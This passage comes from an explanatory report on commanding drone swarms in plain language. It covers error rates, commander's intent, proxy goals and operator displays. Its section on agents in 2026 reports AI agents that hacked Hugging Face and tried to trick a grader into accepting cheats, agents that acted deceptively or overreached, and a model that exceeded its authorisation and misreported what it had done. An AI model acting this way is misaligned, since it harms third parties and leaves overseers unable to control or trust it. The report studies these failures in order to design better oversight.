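| Report | Every vessel, or only suspicious ones | A question to the officer |
| Within ten minutes | After the order, after a sighting, or after a boat arrives | A question to the officer |

The last entry alone can change the size of the force. Say the strait is 20 kilometres long and a drone flies one kilometre a minute. If the officer wants a report within ten minutes of a sighting, one drone with a working radio is enough. But that drone takes 40 minutes to fly to the far end and back, so a boat that arrives just after it turns round could go unseen for most of that time. If she wants a report within ten minutes of a boat's arrival, each drone can patrol at most five kilometres, so she needs four.

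The officer also hasn't given an end time or explained what the drones should do if a suspicious boat enters the fishing zone. The software must ask her, use a default or guess.

A parser can't catch these mistakes, because a plan with one drone and a plan with four are both valid. Only the read-back can reveal them, and only if it describes the plan instead of repeating the order. "Watching the strait and reporting within ten minutes" would sound right to the officer however the software had interpreted her order. She would see that something was wrong if the read-back were "One drone, returning to each end of the strait every 40 minutes."

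### How often the conversion works

In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) tested steps 2 to 4 on eleven freely available language models, all small and compressed enough to run on modest hardware. The tasks were simple, such as having the robots wander until they detected a target, approach it and turn red. They used five such tasks to pick the three best models, then tested those models on 50 more examples. They then gave the model Falcon3 extra training on 2,063 artificial pairs of orders and behaviour trees.

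The table shows how many of Falcon3's trees passed the parser on the 50 examples.

| Worked examples included in the prompt | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

Majeed and Majid emphasise the rise from 0% to 72%, because users shouldn't have to supply examples. But a designer can put the same two examples into every prompt without the user seeing them, so 98% is probably nearer to what a finished system would achieve. The parser sorted failures into four types: answers that weren't in the required format at all, answers with broken formatting, trees with missing parts, and trees containing actions the robots don't have.

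All four are errors of form, and the parser catches them before a robot moves. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that a tree can pass the parser and still do the wrong thing. They compared the text of the trees with reference answers and left simulator tests of whether the robots succeed for later work. They also didn't test the filter meant to reject unsafe orders. Their 98% is therefore the share of plans that were well formed, and the share that were correct could be a good deal lower.

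Transcribing speech introduces errors before the language model processes an order. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken orders for a group of five drones. The system recognised 13 actions, such as "survey", "land" and "abort", and nine possible addressees, such as "drone two" or "team red". A program composed the orders, and a speech synthesiser read them out in 14 voices covering 11 accents, with and without background noise. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a small language model extracted the action and the addressee.

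In one version, the model also corrected likely mishearings. A number normally follows the word "drone", so it changed "drone too" to "drone two". These are the results after 10,000 rounds:

| Correctly identified | Noisy, no correction | Noisy, with correction | Clean, no correction | Clean, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 76.0% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Addressee | 51.3% | 70.4% | 57.4% | 75.4% |
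| Both | 42.5% | 62.9% | 50.6% | 70.5% |

Even with clean sound and correction, the system got three orders in ten at least partly wrong. The test was harder in some ways because the experimenters deliberately left the addressee out of some orders, and some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand. But it was also easier in that no speaker was frightened, out of breath or changing their mind mid-sentence.

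Many errors came from words that sound alike. The software transcribed "red" as "read", "drone" as "drum" and "show feed" as "Sophie". It was least accurate on short words such as "zoom" and almost always recognized "altitude". A designer could therefore avoid some errors by choosing longer, more distinctive command words.

The confusion between "abort" and "suspend" is more serious, because better speech recognition won't fix it. "Abort" ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, whereas "suspend" makes it hover. An operator who shouts "stop what you are doing" could mean either. Ameri and colleagues also measured what they call catastrophic failures, in which the system wrongly carries out a critical command such as "abort" or "land". Correction reduced the rate of these failures from 0.414 to 0.153 in noise and from 0.320 to 0.074 in clean audio. Ameri and colleagues don't make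 clear what the rates are fractions of, so the reduction is more informative than the rates themselves.

As further protection, Ameri and colleagues have the language model attach a confidence score to each interpretation and lower the score whenever it has corrected a word. The system acts if the score is high, asks the operator to confirm the interpretation if it is middling, and asks them to repeat the order if it is low. Critical commands always need confirmation. No operator took part in the experiment, so it can't show how many mistakes people would catch when asked to confirm. Ameri and colleagues recognise that a system which keeps asking for confirmation becomes unusable.

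### Scout AI's Fury

In 2026, the American start-up Scout AI demonstrated its Fury Orchestrator software on real vehicles in a closed military test in California. Jacobs describes the test in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, based on reporting by *Wired*. After someone entered a command phrase, a large language model planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and the drones it carried. The drones found an unarmed truck, and one of them destroyed it. Nobody intervened during this process, so the operator's judgement could enter only through the order and any checks made before launch.

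Most of what is known about Fury's interface comes from its maker, Scout AI. In New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, the company says that a commander can tell Fury to "find the red vehicle" and it will work out how, sending other drones to scout if necessary. The company also claims that Fury can control machines from different manufacturers by reading their technical documents, and its chief executive, Colby Adcock, says that Fury "keeps the human at the center". NextGen Defense reports that Fury verifies a mission plan before assigning roles, but doesn't say what it checks. A check limited to fuel and distance, for example, would not catch a plan that sends drones after the wrong red vehicle.

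Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, thinks the US needs AI in defence to stay competitive, but he doubts that anyone can easily verify that such models behave reliably and securely. Jacobs points out that civilian versions sometimes fail at much simpler tasks, such as online shopping. One successful strike on a test truck doesn't resolve Horowitz's doubt, because it doesn't establish a failure rate or show how Fury handles an ambiguous order. Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment.

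In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge experiment of 8 January 2026, a lead drone directed three others against simulated tanks. The contractor Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. If that is accurate, the most serious decision, which targets to attack, didn't depend on how software interpreted a plain-language command.

### Language against menus

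Plain language has advantages over a menu. Most people speak faster than they type, and a soldier who gives orders by voice can keep her hands on a weapon and her eyes on her surroundings. She also needs less training, at least at first. Language also covers situations that nobody has written a play for. An officer without a play for smugglers who swim ashore could still say "look for swimmers between that ship and the beach".

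Donovan's argument that people already command in plain language is only partly right. Soldiers spend years learning what terms like "echelon left" mean, and a subordinate who doesn't understand an order can ask about it. An operator who talks to software also has to learn which phrases it handles well, and she may learn this from its mistakes. Unlike a menu, an empty text box doesn't show her what the machines can do.

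Plays are also easier to test. A play expands into the same kind of plan every time under the same conditions, so an organisation can test it thoroughly before anyone uses it. A language model may write different trees for the same sentence, so someone has to check each plan as it appears. An operator can still misread a play's name, such as "blockade", but once someone notices, a designer can rename the play for everybody.

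Whether spoken commands are fast enough depends on the order. The quicker of the two speech translators in *CommandSwarm* needed about four seconds per utterance, before any planning began. That delay hardly matters for an order to keep watch all night, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel about 80 metres before an order to stop was translated.

The value of a plain-language interface therefore depends largely on how easily operators can catch its errors. Suppose a system misreads 30 orders in 100, about the rate Ameri and colleagues reported for clean audio, and the operator notices 27 of the mistakes. She has to correct more than a quarter of her orders, and three wrong plans still go ahead. If the system misread only two in 100, she would have far less to correct, but she might also read the plans less carefully. An AI agent can also understand an order correctly and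 still exceed its scope.

### Combining the two

Several designs combine language with fixed choices. In *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025), the operator types a few keywords, such as "move", "forward" and "patrol". A language model turns them into four possible commands, and the operator picks one or writes her own. The four options replace the read-back and show her what else her words could mean. But they only help if one of them is the command she wants, and choosing this way would be tiresome for long orders.

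Eumi and colleagues have run only preliminary tests and no large user study. In their results, when the operator entered "run right" as her own command, the module that identifies intent still output "Patrol mode activated". That module relies on simple keyword rules, which the researchers plan to replace.

In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), the operator uses plain language to set up gesture commands before operation starts. The operator makes a hand gesture in front of a camera and describes what the robots should do in response, and a language model writes the code for that behaviour. During operation, the robots respond only to gestures, and the language model is not used unless the operator stops to change something.

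This arrangement lets the operator find errors while they are harmless. Nazzari and colleagues compared generated behaviours with hand-made versions in 270 simulated trials, and 91.4% were close enough to count as successes. New formation shapes were the hardest, with only about 69% succeeding when the operator described them in medium or low detail. In one demonstration, an operator noticed that two new gestures had the same effect, described the problem, and got a correction in 25 seconds.

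Three operators then steered 50 simulated robots through 18 runs and completed all of them. Random errors in the robots' wheel speeds made the work much harder. One operator needed 205 gestures to push two balls into goals at the same time, compared with 26 without the errors. The tests on real robots were small demonstrations with four and six machines. The operators could also see the whole swarm from above, which Nazzari and colleagues consider highly unlikely in real use.

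The officer at the strait could combine these ideas. She speaks her order, and the language model selects an existing play called "watch area" and fills in its fields. The screen outlines the strait and the fishing zone on a map, so she can correct a boundary by dragging it. The software asks her what "within ten minutes" refers to, because the possible answers lead to different plans, but it skips questions about fields where every reasonable answer gives the same plan. Pausing and aborting have separate buttons, so neither depends on the software interpreting a shout correctly.

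## Why might the machine pursue a different outcome from the one intended?

A machine may pursue a different outcome because the order leaves out part of what the operator wants, or because its software contains goals that she didn't choose. Orders between people go wrong in similar ways. In a US Army experiment, company commanders who faced an unexpected event matched their superior's intent in only about a third of cases. In 2026, there were new cases of language-model agents going beyond the tasks people had set them. Designers can make a machine read back its plan, rehearse it, ask questions or drop old goals, but there is little evidence yet on how well these remedies work.

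### An experiment with company commanders

In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested whether officers act on their commander's intent when the plan fails. Four battalion commanders and their staffs each wrote an order for a simulated operation, including a statement of intent. Each battalion had four company commanders, who wrote their own orders to fit the battalion order and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

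An investigator read all the orders and devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, something blocked the company's specific mission, but the company could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company had unexpected success and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether their responses matched his intent.

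The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods counted more strictly and rejected six of the 17. In three, the company commander had stayed in place only because he misread the information. In the other three, his decision differed substantially from that of his superior, who had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34%.

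Neither figure is a general rate of misunderstanding, because the surprises were meant to make the written plan useless. The sample is also small, with 32 episodes from 16 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. But the officers had an advantage that most operators lack, because armies write their intent down and most other organisations leave people to infer it from procedures.

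The successful company commanders first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the statement. One chose a manoeuvre he had no time to complete, and a few refused to act until they had more information. Others kept to their assigned mission even though an event elsewhere on the battlefield had put the larger objective at risk.

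The statements were part of the problem. Army doctrine asked commanders to describe what success would look like, but many also prescribed the method in detail, which doesn't help a subordinate who can no longer use that method. Commanders also write the statement with one situation in mind, and subordinates have to apply it later in another.

Shattuck and Woods cite earlier research on nuclear power plants that found two opposite errors. Some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, while others adapted without knowing enough to reach the goal. A conventional planner seems more prone to the first error, and a language-model agent that can improvise seems more prone to the second. The Army's remedy is to describe the end state and leave the method open. With machines, this therefore carries the risk that they may satisfy the words of the order in a way nobody wanted.

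### How operator and machine compute different errors

A control loop acts on an error, the gap between a goal and the current state of the world. Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, used this idea to explain a problem with software the US Navy was developing to plan missions for unmanned vehicles. Experts who worked with the software sometimes questioned its plans and struggled to understand how it had arrived at them.

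Linegang and colleagues argue that the operator and the machine both track the explicit goals in the order, such as identifying threats in a region. But the operator also has implicit goals that she never enters, such as not alerting the enemy, and the software has goals that its designers programmed in, such as using as little fuel as possible. The operator and the machine therefore measure the mission against different goals and compute different errors.

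In an invented example, an operator orders a drone to photograph five sites on a hostile coast. She would count one point of error for each site missed and one for each time the drone enters enemy radar coverage. The drone's planner also counts one point for each site missed, but it has no penalty for entering radar coverage and adds one point for every ten litres of fuel used above the minimum.

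| Route | Sites missed | Entries into radar coverage | Fuel above minimum | Operator's error | Planner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 2 | 0 litres | 2 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 0 | 0 | 10 litres | 0 | 1 |

The planner chooses the direct route and calculates no error. If wind then blows the drone towards the roundabout route, the error measured against the operator's goals falls but the error measured against the planner's goals rises, so the planner steers the drone back into radar coverage. A more accurate autopilot would only make this correction more reliably. Linegang and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow in this way as the machine acts on one set of goals and the operator responds to another.

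On some missions, an incomplete order still produces the outcome the operator wants. If she were short of fuel and the enemy had no radar, the machine would select the direct route and so would she, so she might not notice that her order left something out. A series of successful missions is therefore weak evidence that an order covers everything she cares about.

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) point out in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* that two commanders could issue identical statements of intent with very different implicit intent. Subordinates slowly learn a particular commander's implicit intent through training and experience with that commander, often by making mistakes. An automated planner that receives only the statement would give both commanders the same plan.

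Linegang and colleagues predict that building the display around whatever experts consider important would make the conflict worse, because experts tend to overlook the built-in goals that shape the plan. They proposed a map with one boundary for the risk of detection and another for physical danger, so that an operator could decide to cross the first but not the second. Some groups of experts praised features that others criticised heavily. The explanation is plausible, but Linegang and colleagues offered it as a model and had not yet tested whether their display reduced the conflict.

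### Three ways to get the wrong outcome

The planner carried out the order for the drone on the hostile coast, but the order lacked a constraint on the drone's exposure to radar. Adding that constraint would solve the problem, but only if somebody thinks of it before the flight.

A second failure occurs when the system pursues a proxy measure, a quantity it can count that stands in for the outcome the operator wants. Suppose a coastguard officer wants to catch smugglers, and the software counts the boats that its drones report. The drones can raise the count by circling a harbour mouth where fishing boats come and go all night, while smugglers land a dinghy on an empty beach. Panels that measure an influence campaign by engagement carry a similar risk. Adding a constraint may not help much, because the planner will search for another way to raise the same count.

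A goal can also become outdated after the operator sets it. At 22:00, the officer orders two drones to follow a yacht. Customs officers search the yacht at 01:00 and find nothing, but no one tells the planner, so the drones keep following it until dawn.

Software can handle an outdated plan more easily than an outdated goal. In the path-planning prototype by Shaikh and Goodrich, a route that was stealthy at the start can become exposed when an enemy moves. The operator still wants stealth, so the robot can look for a better route. In the yacht example, the drones would still follow the wrong boat even with a better route. To detect the problem, the planner would need information about why the officer wanted the yacht followed and evidence that the reason no longer applied.

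### Agents that went too far in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, some of them impossible, and an automated system judged their answers. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR's report found that the agents tried to trick this system into accepting cheats and worked together to learn how to exploit it. The attack on Hugging Face became part of that effort. OpenAI had earlier reported that the attack had a simpler purpose, to steal the solutions to a benchmark (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident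 METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

Both accounts describe a proxy measure that diverged from the desired outcome. OpenAI presumably wanted to know how well the agents could solve security problems, and it used the score as a proxy for that ability. On an impossible problem, an agent could only get a passing score by cheating. The agents caused harm outside the test without anyone having given them a harmful goal.

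METR's conclusion about the agents' purpose is less certain than the fact of the attack. OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators also relied on AI models to search the records, and the agents' reasoning often swayed those models.

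The incident fits a wider pattern. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. This suggests operators should worry about how agents pursue assigned tasks, even if the agents have no goals of their own.

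OpenAI found a related problem in internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September 2026 it shelved the release planned for October. The model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

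The model had also become less likely to stop before it finished a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In the terms that Linegang and colleagues use, a tendency to finish the job regardless of constraints would be a pre-programmed goal, though one produced by training rather than written by a designer. This is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause. The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the model exceeded its scope, but they do show that an operator can't rely on a constraint merely because she has stated it.

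### Read-back

Armies check understanding by having subordinates repeat and explain their orders. A former US Army battalion commander describes two such techniques, the confirmation brief and the backbrief, in Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me*. He recommends them from experience and doesn't cite any tests.

The Army experiment gives some reason to doubt that briefing orders back is enough. All 16 company commanders had done so, yet most of their responses to the surprises still failed the stricter count. The experiment had no group that skipped the briefing, so it may have prevented worse results. But a subordinate who explains the plan shows only that he understands what to do if the plan works. Shattuck and Woods suggest also checking his understanding with hypothetical situations.

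A machine's read-back has the same limit. If the operator forgot to mention secrecy, an accurate description of the drone's route helps only if it shows the route crossing the enemy's radar coverage. Read-back also can't show that a goal will be out of date three hours later. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that an agent's description of its own work may be wrong, so a separate program should produce the read-back from the planned commands and the later report from the recorded actions.

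### Rehearsal

The evidence for rehearsal is somewhat better, though it comes from human teams rather than machines. Orvis and colleagues developed a pocket card that helps a company commander describe a scenario, ask "what if" questions, and compare subordinates' answers and reasoning with his own. They tried the method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, and each team discussed at least two scenarios for 45 to 75 minutes. Subordinates' responses to a questionnaire came to match their leader's significantly more closely. About 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

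Orvis and colleagues measured this immediately before and after the discussion and had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from answering similar questions twice or from spending an hour together. Some teams were strangers with a randomly chosen leader. The researchers didn't test whether the soldiers would act differently when a real plan failed.

With a machine, the operator could run the plan in a simulator and change the conditions. The coastguard officer might simulate fog, a broken drone and a yacht that turns out to be innocent, then compare the planner's response with what she would do. This could expose all three failures before any drone takes off, although someone has to think of each situation first, as with Bainbridge's training simulators.

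OpenAI's internal testing revealed the scope problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public release. In July, however, the harm began in the tests themselves, because the agents could gain by manipulating the score and could reach systems outside the test. A rehearsal needs secure isolation, and its designers should treat any score as another proxy measure. Someone also has to examine what the agents did to earn a high score.

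### Questions for the operator

A machine can ask the operator to clarify an ambiguous order, such as one for a report due "within ten minutes", but only if its software detects the ambiguity. The planner in the hostile coast example would not ask about radar, because it calculated an error of zero.

Designers can partly address this by requiring the machine to ask before certain kinds of action, however confident it is in its plan. For example, an agent might need permission to use any outside service that the order doesn't mention. A separate program should enforce the rule, since an agent that tends to exceed its scope may also fail to ask.

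Questions take time and attention. Some of the unsuccessful company commanders waited for more information when they needed to act, and a drone behind a headland may have no radio link for asking questions. Shattuck and Woods note that a supervisor most needs information during an unexpected event, when the people on the spot are busiest. A machine can answer a supervisor's questions without losing time, but one operator may receive questions from a dozen machines at once. Jain's comments indicate that even a leading developer hasn't settled how often an agent should stop and ask.

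### Goals that expire

An expiry time makes the operator reconsider a goal after a set period. The officer could order the drones to follow the yacht for two hours. They would then return to their patrol unless she renewed the order. She would lose at most two hours of surveillance to a mistake, or less if she cancelled the order sooner.

The closest design in the research is the set of prompts in Shaikh and Goodrich's path planner. Each prompt shows the robot's current path beside a newly planned one, and the operator chooses whether to switch. A history of the path's changing colours shows her how far it has drifted from the mixture she chose. Shaikh and Goodrich planned to limit how often the prompts appear to avoid annoying her.

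The reported results from in-house simulations were promising, but the planned user study had not yet been run. The operator is also prompted more directly about the path than about the goal, so an operator could agree to a safer path and still send the robot somewhere it is no longer needed.

Expiry can also cause harm if the operator misses the reminder. If she is dealing with another boat and a watch ends at 02:00, the shore is left uncovered, so each goal needs a sensible fallback. Constraints generally shouldn't expire on the same timer as goals. The officer can let the order to follow the yacht lapse, but the airport's approach path should stay closed to drones until somebody deliberately opens it.

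## What must the operator see while the system works?

The operator must see how close the system is to the outcome she asked for, what it is doing and why, and what is likely to happen next. She also needs to know how old and how certain that information is. In most experiments, people were better at judging a machine's plans when the display showed the machine's reasoning. Further detail has helped less reliably. In a 2026 study, people who saw explanations were more likely to abandon a correct judgement in favour of the machine's wrong one.

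### Three levels of situation awareness

In 1995, Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates them with a military pilot who perceives three enemy aircraft, understands from their spacing and location what they are trying to do, and projects how likely they are to attack.

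A display must support each level differently. For perception, the coastguard officer from the earlier examples needs to find facts quickly, such as each drone's position and battery charge. A map with status icons does this well. For comprehension, the display must relate those facts to her goal. A charge of 30% means little by itself, but if the display says "drone 7 can't finish its sector", she can see that the watch is at risk. For projection, the display must show what will happen next, for example that the beach near the harbour will go unwatched from 02:40. If the screen has only a map, she must do the comprehension and projection herself for all twelve drones.

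### Showing the machine's reasoning

When software chooses the actions, the operator has to understand the software as well as the sea. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's levels for this purpose at the US Army Research Laboratory. In the coastline watch, a display built on their model might give the officer these messages:

- **Current action:** Drone 4 is leaving sector 6 to relieve drone 9.
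- **Reasoning:** Drone 9 is low on battery, and drone 4 is the nearest one with a thermal camera.
- **Projected result:** Sector 6 will go unwatched for 8 to 14 minutes, depending on the wind.

The range in the last message shows the software's uncertainty. In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the action and the projected result. When Bhaskara reviewed the research in 2017, nobody had tested that suggestion.

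Chen and colleagues expect a good display to make software more transparent and so lower an operator's trust in it when it is unreliable, so that she accepts its good recommendations and rejects its bad ones. An experiment has to count both correct acceptances and correct rejections, because an operator who accepts everything will accept every good recommendation.

### The IMPACT experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model on a simplified version of IMPACT, the base-defence system with a menu of plays. Participants acted as the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and each did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. For each mission, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Plan A was right in five of every eight missions. In the other three,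 the commander's intent or an intelligence report made plan B right.

Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the simplest one, from which the first row follows:

| What the display showed | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | about 76% | about 55% |
| The plan and the reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasoning, and the projection with its uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

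Always accepting plan A would have been right in 62.5% of missions. Participants who saw only the plan did hardly better, at about 68% when the two columns are weighted by how often plan A was right. The fullest display raised this to 86%. Most of that gain came from rejecting bad plans, which is the main reason for having a person approve them.

Participants' workload and response times did not rise with the added information, although earlier studies had found that transparency required more time and effort, and Chen and colleagues had expected the same.

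Two features of the experiment probably made the operator's job easier than it would be in real use. The software was wrong so often that participants had good reason to check it. The information explaining its recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong.

Later experiments supported showing the system's reasoning more clearly than they supported showing its uncertainty. In a follow-up to the IMPACT study, described in *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), researchers separated the uncertainty from the projection. Participants made better decisions when they saw the uncertainty, especially when they needed to reject plan A, but they did not trust the software more. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017) that showing uncertainty may make people like and trust an interface less. If so, a designer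 who relies on users' ratings might remove a feature that helps users catch errors.

In another study, researchers paused a simulation of a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers to question participants. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and likely results best when the display showed predictions, but this advantage disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment in choosing drones for missions, likewise found no benefit from displaying the software's confidence.

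Even a simple fact can lead to worse decisions if the operator can't tell what it implies. Wright and others had participants guide a simulated convoy with software that sometimes recommended a new route. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also gave the age of the report (one hour, for example), that benefit disappeared. The age seems to have created ambiguity, because participants couldn't tell whether hour-old fog was still there.

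The benefits of transparency may also depend on how much work the software has taken over. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports that transparency helped people supervise plant automation that ran single components, but a third experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures. The benefit may therefore not carry over to outcome-setting interfaces, whose software does much more than run single components.

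### When explanations mislead

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a system's explanation may be wrong. In the experiment, 142 students repeatedly chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The weights of these factors differed for each mission. Some students saw bar charts of the system's calculations, which sometimes contained errors. Every student completed 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without one.

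Recommendations made the students faster and more accurate but worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. The charts significantly improved their choices only when shown with a recommendation. An interface can therefore improve the average decision while making the operator less able to check the data behind it.

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, found a larger effect. They gave 57 people with some experience of AI the same 20 verdicts, 14 right and six wrong, from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence. Participants made one judgement before using the interface and another afterwards.

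| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but participants who received them did only slightly better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. Agreeing with the software helped them because it was usually right. If it had been wrong more often, the same habit could have made them less accurate than the group without explanations.

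The chatbot group rated their tool slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated theirs, even though the chatbot group gave up nearly all their correct judgements when the software contradicted them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the verdicts easier to accept, while the dashboard's raw data encouraged people to check for themselves. The evidence for the last row is weak, because each person saw only six wrong verdicts and results varied widely between people. The participants were also reviewing past incidents rather than running a live operation.

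Language-model agents add another difficulty because the model that does the work also reports on it, whereas older displays took their content from fields that a designer had chosen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) makes this point and cites a proposal by Chan and others to watch agents through outside means, such as activity logs and real-time monitoring. As with read-back, this is a reason to build reports from recorded actions. The agent can still explain why it acted, but the display should mark the explanation as the agent's own.

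Professionals may also judge an explanation by the quality of the work it describes. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from air traffic controllers who watched software agents direct simulated traffic. The controllers considered it essential to see how the agents made decisions, but they trusted an agent only if they could make sense of its decisions during live work and considered its actions competent.

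### Project Cybersyn

An operator can study the reasons for one plan, but not an explanation for each of a thousand events. Monitoring by exception alerts her only when something looks abnormal, so she has less to read. An early attempt at this was Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's government in Chile developed between 1971 and 1973 to manage newly nationalised factories.

The British management theorist Stafford Beer worked on Project Cybersyn in Allende's Chile. Arsenal for Democracy's *AFD Ep 362 Project Cybersyn in Allendes Chile* (2021) describes an operations room with a wall of data screens, red lights that flashed in an economic emergency, and swivel chairs with controls in the armrests. According to KoozArch's *How to Manage a National Economy*, a team from Chile and England took less than two years to connect the factories to the government by telex, a network of teleprinters.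 The project also included statistical software and an economic simulator.

The factories sent production indicators by telex. The software, called Cyberstride, used past data to set a normal range for each indicator and issued a warning when a value fell outside it. According to an account quoted by the P2P Foundation, only the factory's government-appointed manager was meant to receive the warning at first. If he didn't solve the problem within a set time, the Cyberstride team would alert the next level of management. This gave the factory some independence and would have kept small problems off the screens in Santiago.

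In practice, the staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time instead of waiting, according to *Project Cybersyn*, a commentary on the historian Eden Medina's research. The warnings didn't include solutions, so managers and officials had to scramble to find things like alternative supplies. Engineers had visited each plant to choose its indicators, and the workers had little say.

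The telex network was the most successful part. The government used it to coordinate deliveries when truck owners went on strike in October 1972. But the full system was still unfinished when the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended it, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*. Nobody knows whether the complete design would have improved the economy. The system's failure to escalate warnings in stages is more instructive, because the software could not enforce that rule on people at the centre who wanted to know everything immediately.

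A statistical test also produces warnings when nothing is wrong. If a ministry watches 1,000 indicators and sets each range to include 95% of normal days, it will receive about 50 false warnings on an ordinary day.

### The arithmetic of alerts

False alarms matter even more when real threats are rare. Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 radar tracks, of which 10 are threats. It catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless tracks:

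- 95% of 10 threats gives 9.5 real alerts.
- 2% of 9,990 harmless tracks gives about 200 false alerts.
- The operator receives about 209 alerts, and about 4.5% of them are real.

A supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as having a false-alarm rate of 2%, even though more than 95% of its alerts would be false. The first figure is the share of harmless tracks that trigger an alert, and the second is the share of alerts that are false, which is what the operator experiences. If she spends two minutes on each alert, she'll work for seven hours to find nine or ten threats, and she'll have less attention for the other machines she supervises.

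She will also learn from experience that most alerts are false. Chen and colleagues note that frequent false alarms can lead people to stop using automation. They also distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when there isn't one. This detector's operator has a weak reason to comply, because only one in 22 of the tracks with an alert is a threat, but a strong reason to rely, because only about one in 20,000 of the tracks without an alert is a threat.

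Designers can change the threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alert. The middle row below shows the detector just described, and the other two rows use invented rates for the same detector at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Threats caught | Harmless tracks flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Checking time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 (99%) | 999 (10%) | 1,009 | 1% | 34 hours |
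| Middle | 9.5 (95%) | 200 (2%) | 209 | 4.5% | 7 hours |
| High | 8 (80%) | 20 (0.2%) | 28 | 29% | 56 minutes |

Raising the threshold from the middle setting to the high one removes 180 false alerts but makes the system miss another 1.5 threats, or one extra missed threat for every 120 wasted checks avoided. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, and the answer should be different for a smuggler's dinghy than for a missile.

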